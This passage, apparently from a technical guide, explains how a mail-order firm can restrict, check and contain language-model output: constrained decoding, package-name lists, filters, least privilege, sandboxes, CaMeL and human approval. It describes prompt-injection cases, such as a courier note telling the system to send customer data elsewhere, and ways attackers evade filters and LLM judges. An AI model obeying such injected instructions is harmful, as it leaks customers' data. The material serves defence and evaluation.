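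Article 50 of the same law contains the labelling duties and set August 2, 2026 as their starting date. A company that provides an image generator must mark its output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. A firm that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that the picture is artificial. The law's definition of a deepfake covers objects and places as well as people, so a convincing picture of a real lamp in a customer's real living room may need a visible notice. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The Commission's proposal for this year's revision of the Act included extra time for generators already on the market, so the deadline for machine-readable marks can depend on when a system was launched.

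The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of mark. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, called for several layers, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique was enough. The firm should check that its website keeps the metadata when it resizes pictures for the gallery. The firm can also print "AI-generated" under each picture, although copies posted elsewhere won't include that caption.

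## Restricting and checking output before it is used

A label such as "AI-generated" informs people about a picture that is already public, but the mail-order firm can also act earlier. It can block certain tokens while the model is generating text, check the finished output before other software acts on it, and limit the damage that any output can do. Blocking tokens can guarantee that a refund decision is one of two permitted words, but not that it is the right one. A filter on finished text reduces the number of bad outputs but cannot guarantee that any particular output is good. A spending limit in the payment system holds even if the model and the filter both fail.

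### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar, schema or list. Suppose the assistant fills in a form for the payment system, and the field "decision" may contain only "approve" or "refuse". The software repeats four steps:

1. It works out which permitted words the text so far could still become. At the start of the field, both are possible.
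2. It goes through the vocabulary and keeps each token that continues at least one of these words.
3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of exactly zero. The other probabilities rise in proportion until they add up to 1.
4. It samples a token and returns to the first step. Once a word is complete, it allows only the closing quotation mark.

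Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express the masking as a formula. For a token s that follows the text h,

P_C(s | h) = P(s | h) / Z(h) if s is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where P is the model's own probability and Z(h) is the total probability of all allowed tokens.

To restrict output to a whole programming language, a parser must read the unfinished text at every step and return the allowed tokens. This used to slow generation considerably. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation, after some preprocessing for each combination of grammar and vocabulary. The operator also needs access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's service did not provide them at the time. A firm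 that rents its model therefore depends on the supplier to offer the feature.

### How masking can distort a choice

Suppose the tokenizer stores "approve" as one token but splits "refuse" into "ref" and "use". The token "ref" also begins "refund", which is what the model is inclined to write:

| Position | Token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the field | approve | 0.30 | 0.33 |
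| Start of the field | ref | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Start of the field | all others | 0.10 | 0 |
| After "ref" | use | 0.10 | 1 |
| After "ref" | und | 0.90 | 0 |

Without masking, the model would write "approve" with a probability of 0.30. It would write "refuse" with a probability of only 0.06, because it starts with "ref" with a probability of 0.60 and then continues to "refuse" with a probability of 0.10. Between these two answers, "approve" should therefore be chosen 0.30 / 0.36, or 83 per cent, of the time. With masking, however, "refuse" is twice as likely as "approve". The mask allows "ref" because it can still become "refuse", but takes no account of how unlikely that is. When the model writes "ref" as the start of "refund", the mask forces it to write "refuse" instead, and the customer is refused.

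*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A grammar permits strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, which leaves 17 strings. If the model assigns every string the same probability, it should produce 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it still chooses 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

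The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to complete a permitted string. In the refund example, that chance is 1 for "approve" and 0.10 for "ref", which gives 0.30 and 0.06 again. With two permitted words, the software can calculate the probability of each complete word and choose between them. A database language has far too many possible continuations to do this exactly, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate the correction from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. On average, the gap to the correct distribution, measured by KL divergence, was four to five times smaller than with plain masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking, whereas an older method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

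A developer can also log Z to keep the evidence that masking removes. Here Z is 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and the low second value shows that the model would probably have produced something the field doesn't permit. The software can send cases with low values to a person. Adding a third permitted answer, such as "unsure", means the model doesn't have to choose between the other two.

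### Valid form with wrong content

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking does not make a correct answer less likely if the answer is permitted and the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the answer's probability by the Z value at each step, and no Z value exceeds 1. In the refund example, "approve" rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and "refuse" from 0.06 to 0.67, so whichever is correct becomes more likely. The proof is compatible with the distortion because it compares masked with unmasked output, where "refund" counts as a wrong answer. If the right decision is a partial refund, which the field doesn't permit, its probability falls to zero.

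Experiments on small models look less reassuring. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5 per cent of the outputs had the right structure and 19.7 per cent had the right answer. When the software enforced a structure with room only for the answer, all the outputs were valid but only 11.0 per cent were right. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent. One of the three models improved, because it had been so bad at writing JSON unaided.

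Ray also had one of these models create 200 calendar entries. Both methods produced valid entries every time, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5 per cent with the prompt alone to 48.0 per cent with the enforced structure. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

The calendar result is hard to attribute to masking, because the entries were already valid without it and a mask that removed only invalid output would have changed nothing. The two set-ups probably differed in some other way, such as the wording of the prompt, or the spacing and order of fields that the software imposed. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from tests on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models often did worse when they had to reason inside a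 JSON field than when they reasoned freely. But when the prompt and format were the same, masked generation generally matched or beat unmasked generation. They attribute most of the losses reported elsewhere to prompts and formats.

The two studies disagree about the cause, but both broadly support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one way of switching from free to constrained text added fewer than 15 tokens. The benefit of masking may be smaller for stronger models. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that well-matched constraints helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

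Constraints can also use facts the firm already knows. For each request, the software can look up the customer's orders and permit only those order numbers and amounts no higher than the price paid, so the model can't put a stranger's order number in the order-number field. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, constraints on the content of the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters, gave more consistent gains than constraints on format alone. However, the firm can't use its database to check whether the lamp was really broken.

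### Package names from a fixed list

Some facts can be checked against a list, such as whether a software package exists. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to prevent models from inventing package names. The tool intervenes only after the command "pip install" appears in a block of code. From there until the end of the line, it allows only tokens that continue a name on the list, and the model can end a name only where the list has a complete one. In the experiments, the list contained all 706,618 names on PyPI, the Python registry.

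Checking every name on the list for every possible token would be slow, so the tool converts the list into an automaton, a network of states in which each character leads from one state to the next. After "nump", for example, only certain characters continue a real name. Building the automaton for the whole registry takes about 4.4 seconds, but the tool does this once and then loads the stored result in less than a tenth of a second.

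The researchers tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 generated requests per model. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3 and 8.4 per cent to zero for every model, and generation took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Further training on examples without invented names had left 2.7 per cent for one model and 10.3 per cent for another. It had also cut the first model's score on a standard test of general programming ability from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent. PackMonitor left scores on this test unchanged, which is unsurprising because the test involves writing short functions, where the tool rarely needs to intervene.

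The zero follows from the design and doesn't depend on the five models, but it applies only to the names in these commands. The tested version did not cover files that list a project's packages, other configuration files, or agents that install software by themselves. The list also contained everything on PyPI, so an invented name that an attacker has since registered would pass. A firm can use its own list of reviewed packages instead, but this blocks a useful new package until somebody adds it.

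The mask can still lead the model to a real package that is the wrong one. For example, if the model starts to write "google-protobuf", an invented name for the package "protobuf", then once it has written "google-", the mask can only steer it to an existing package whose name begins that way. With the tool, four of the five models recommended almost as many packages as before, and the fifth recommended 50% more, so the tool did not simply suppress recommendations. These counts do not show whether the packages suited the task.

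### Defences that only lower the rate

Most other methods make invented names less likely without ruling them out. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these methods on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were asked to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. In a second, hostile test, the user told the model to install and use a package that did not exist.

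The table shows the share of invented packages among those recommended. Each figure is a simple average of the published rates for the 32 combinations of model and language:

| Defence | What it does | Ordinary requests | Hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Samples tokens at temperature 1 | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most probable token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% | 74.8% |
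| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain support between the early and late layers of the network | 38.0% | 84.9% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies a similar comparison only at selected tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| Nudging | Lets a second model choose when the first is uncertain | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-Refine | Has the model criticise and revise its own answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval | Adds package information from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |

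Retrieval had the lowest average rate in both tests, but its effect depended on the language. With ordinary requests, it lowered the rate for every model in Python and Ruby and for seven of the eight in Rust, but raised it for seven of the eight in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suggest checking the JavaScript index and the retrieval settings before relying on retrieval.

The five methods that change only how the system picks tokens gave little or no protection against hostile requests. A false name in the prompt becomes a likely continuation, and these methods only compare probabilities, so they have no information to show that it is false. Retrieval adds such information to the prompt, but the model can still generate the name, whereas a mask would prevent the model from completing it.

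A lower rate of invented names can also mean fewer useful recommendations, since a model could avoid inventing names by recommending no packages at all. Djire and colleagues therefore also measured how well the recommended packages fitted each task. Greedy decoding did best on this measure, but it lowered the rate of invented names only modestly.

All these rates are far higher than those for the larger models in Churilov's study, so they are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating today's risk. They exclude Python's built-in modules, such as "math", which are real but not on PyPI. Counting these as inventions would have raised some averages by up to 9.4 percentage points.

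### Exact checks on finished output

A firm that can't control decoding can still check the finished text. If a program rejects every output that doesn't fit a schema, the accepted ones have the same guaranteed form as with constrained decoding, though the model may need several attempts. If 2 per cent of outputs are malformed and the attempts are independent, three attempts all fail in 0.02³ of cases, or 8 in a million. The attempts aren't independent if the failure has a persistent cause, such as a customer name that breaks the format, which can make them all fail together.

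The software can then compare the contents with the firm's records, as it would for an order typed into a web form. Encoding the text for its destination keeps characters from acting as commands there, whatever the model wrote. This applies to emails too, and OWASP lists unescaped text in email templates as a route to phishing. These checks are reliable because each is limited to a narrow question with a definite answer, such as whether order 4821 belongs to this customer.

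Generated code is harder to check. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can trace untrusted input to a dangerous function. It is much less likely to detect that a page displaying an order never checks who is requesting it, because no dangerous function is involved and the tool has no record of the firm's rules. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, also shows that no analyser can correctly answer every such question about the behaviour of every program. Any practical tool therefore misses some flaws, raises some false alarms or leaves some questions undecided.

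A clean report from a code scanner can also be misleading, because a scanner may find less in code that it can't parse properly. Djire and colleagues scanned their models' programs and found almost no suspicious patterns in most of the code produced with DoLa, nudging and contrastive decoding, but the same methods introduced more syntax errors.

Tests of how a program behaves complement static analysis, but the firm needs to test both function and security. When Ma and colleagues had AI systems repair flaws in software that uses language models, an average of 72.3 per cent of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. A firm that ran only one set of tests would have accepted many of these patches.

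### What a filter lets through

Often no exact check exists. Whether a reply is insulting, misleading or dangerous depends on its meaning, so firms use a classifier or a second language model to judge it. Both make mistakes, and the text being graded can also sway the language model.

Suppose the assistant produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are bad. A filter catches 95 per cent of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It blocks 950 bad outputs and lets 50 through. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 good outputs, so fewer than one in eleven blocked outputs is bad.

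The same filter looks much better when bad outputs are common:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs let through | Good outputs blocked | Share of blocked outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

A supplier that tests its filter on a collection in which half the examples are bad can truthfully report that 99 per cent of its flags are correct, but that share will be lower in a service where bad outputs are rarer. The buyer needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and an estimate of how common bad outputs are in its own service.

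A stricter filter lets fewer bad outputs through but blocks more good ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are bad. A setting that catches 99 per cent of bad outputs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones would let 10 bad outputs through and block 49,950 good ones. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the output is a reply about delivery times, a false alarm may annoy a customer more than a clumsy sentence would. If it is a command that deletes records, preventing a bad one may justify many false alarms.

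If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the two together would miss only 2.5 bad outputs on average and block about 19,900 good ones. But filters often fail on the same examples, especially if they were trained on similar data. If neither filter can recognise half of the 50 bad outputs that the first one missed, about 26 still get through, while the number of false alarms may be nearly as high.

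These calculations hold only if bad outputs arise by accident. People can deliberately evade filters, so a filter may catch a far smaller share of attacks than of ordinary errors.

The firm must also decide what to do when the filter flags a reply. Running the model again is inexpensive and often helps when random token selection caused the fault. A fixed reply such as "A colleague will contact you" is safe but unhelpful. Streaming complicates both options because the customer may read most of a reply before the filter can check all of it. OWASP also recommends logging outputs and monitoring them for unusual patterns. A sudden doubling of the flag rate can reveal a fault even when most flags are false alarms.

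### Limiting what output can do

Containment starts from the assumption that some bad output will get through. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. The firm's assistant needs to refund orders, but it doesn't need to choose the account that receives the money. The payment system can send every refund to the card that paid for the order, reject refunds above the original price, and cap total refunds at €2,000 a day. The firm then loses at most €2,000 a day through false refunds, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee depends on correct code in the payment system, so the firm doesn't need to estimate how often the model fails.

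If a faulty batch of lamps leads to €5,000 of justified claims in one day, the limit makes most of those customers wait. A person at the firm can raise the limit, but should do so outside the conversation that the model controls.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which generated code can run without reaching the rest of the computer. The operator decides which files the code can read, how much memory and time it gets, and whether it can use the network. A program that only needs to calculate an average price, for example, doesn't need access to the network or the customer database. Flaws in a sandbox can weaken its isolation, and even a sandbox without flaws does not control what passes through the channels it leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email. An injected instruction can make such a system send private data in an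 ordinary-looking message without escaping the sandbox.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls what may pass through such channels. It separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

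Suppose an employee of the mail-order firm writes, "Email the customer of order 4821 the delivery date from the courier's note." The privileged model sees this request but not the note, and writes a short program:

1. Fetch the courier's note for order 4821.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the delivery date.
3. Look up the customer's address in the firm's database.
4. Send the date to that address.

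If the note contains an instruction to send the customer's details to someone else, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return the wrong text in place of a date. It can't add a step or change the recipient. If another plan took an email address from the note itself, the interpreter would mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, and the policy could forbid sending private data to that address.

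*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, with comparable task performance. CaMeL's main measured drawback is the extra text it requires. Using a 2024 version of GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. At the lower prices from the earlier example, an exchange that cost $0.0008 would cost about $0.0022. The same paper proposes a cheaper defence, which used about half the input tokens of the undefended system but nearly as many output tokens as CaMeL.

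The protection covers actions and the flow of data, but not whether the data is true. A forged note can still give the wrong delivery date, which the system will email to the customer. Restricting that field to a valid date would block a fraudulent message, but not a false date. Some requests also can't be planned without reading the untrusted text. If the employee writes, "Do whatever the courier asks in this note," the note has to influence the actions, and somebody must decide which influences are acceptable.

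The policies and the interpreter must also be correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the interpreter is based on Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows. It suggests a language whose types include the security labels, so that software could reject some forbidden flows before the program runs.

### Human approval

A person can also approve an action before the software carries it out. This works best for actions that are rare, costly and hard to undo. If the assistant proposes three refunds a week of more than €500 each, an employee has time to look at each order. The same employee can't give much attention to each of the 10,940 flags raised from a million outputs in the filter example. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 91 hours, and more than 90 per cent would be false alarms.

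People also approve things they should refuse, as most developers did when Anthropic planted a dangerous command in their sessions. That test covered only one kind of work and one command, so its result isn't a general rate for human review. It still shows that a firm should test its approval step by occasionally inserting harmless cases that a reviewer ought to reject.

If the approval screen displays only the assistant's summary, such as "Customer is entitled to a refund of 39.90", the reviewer depends on the same model whose decision they are supposed to check. The screen should take the recipient, amount and order history directly from the firm's records and show the exact action the software will perform. The software must then perform that action unchanged, because approval does not protect the firm if the model can still edit the amount.

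### Why security for open-ended output is hard to measure

Many of these defences replace a broad question that often has no definite answer, such as "Is this reply harmful?", with a narrow one that does, such as "Is this package on the list?" Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models suffers from broad questions, and that its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with classifiers.

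Attacks on language models are hard to define. People disagree about which outputs are harmful, and the attacker may write anything, with no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in attacks on images. It also isn't obvious what counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that repeats a forbidden passage supplied by the user has produced forbidden text, but the user has learned nothing new.

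The problem is harder to solve partly because defenders can't search for the worst case. With images, an algorithm can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and these automatic attacks consistently beat human attempts. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Human experts still find stronger attacks than algorithms do, according to Rando and colleagues, so a defence may pass every automatic test and fail when a skilled person tries to break it. Some older defences also came with mathematical guarantees for a limited range of changes to the input, and without such a limit there is little to base a proof on.

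Evaluations often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the reply is harmless. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, the filter blocks the outputs that the judge would mark as harmful and passes the harmful ones that the judge would also miss, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score whatever its real effect. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes it difficult to repeat an earlier test.

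One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, the limit on pixel changes never described real attackers, and researchers could invent similar limits for text if they wanted tidier results. Rando and colleagues accept that studying messy real systems is valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems that can be defined formally, and they want each paper to state which of the two purposes it serves.

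Another objection is that layers of imperfect defences may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users, but they worry that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses may remain undiscovered. This is a stronger argument against secrecy than against layers. A spending limit works just as well when the attacker knows about it, and a firm can let outsiders test its filters without relying on any single filter.

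The most direct objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be generally true, but they see barely any improvement in worst-case security, because most models still produce harmful output under some attack. The paper's full title, which claims that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", therefore overstates its argument. Average improvements matter to the mail-order firm because most of its customers aren't attacking anything, but they matter less for a tool with access to the whole customer database, where a single successful attack may be enough.

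The criticism applies most to filters and judges, whose measured rates depend on what the testers thought to try. It applies less to PackMonitor's zero, because anyone can check a name against the list. CaMeL falls in between. Rando and colleagues count AgentDojo among the more rigorous tests because software can determine exactly whether an injected action took place, but they note that adding tasks is expensive and that the environment is simulated. CaMeL's interpreter can enforce a policy against attacks that aren't in the benchmark, but the benchmark can't show whether a firm has written the right policy for its own tools.
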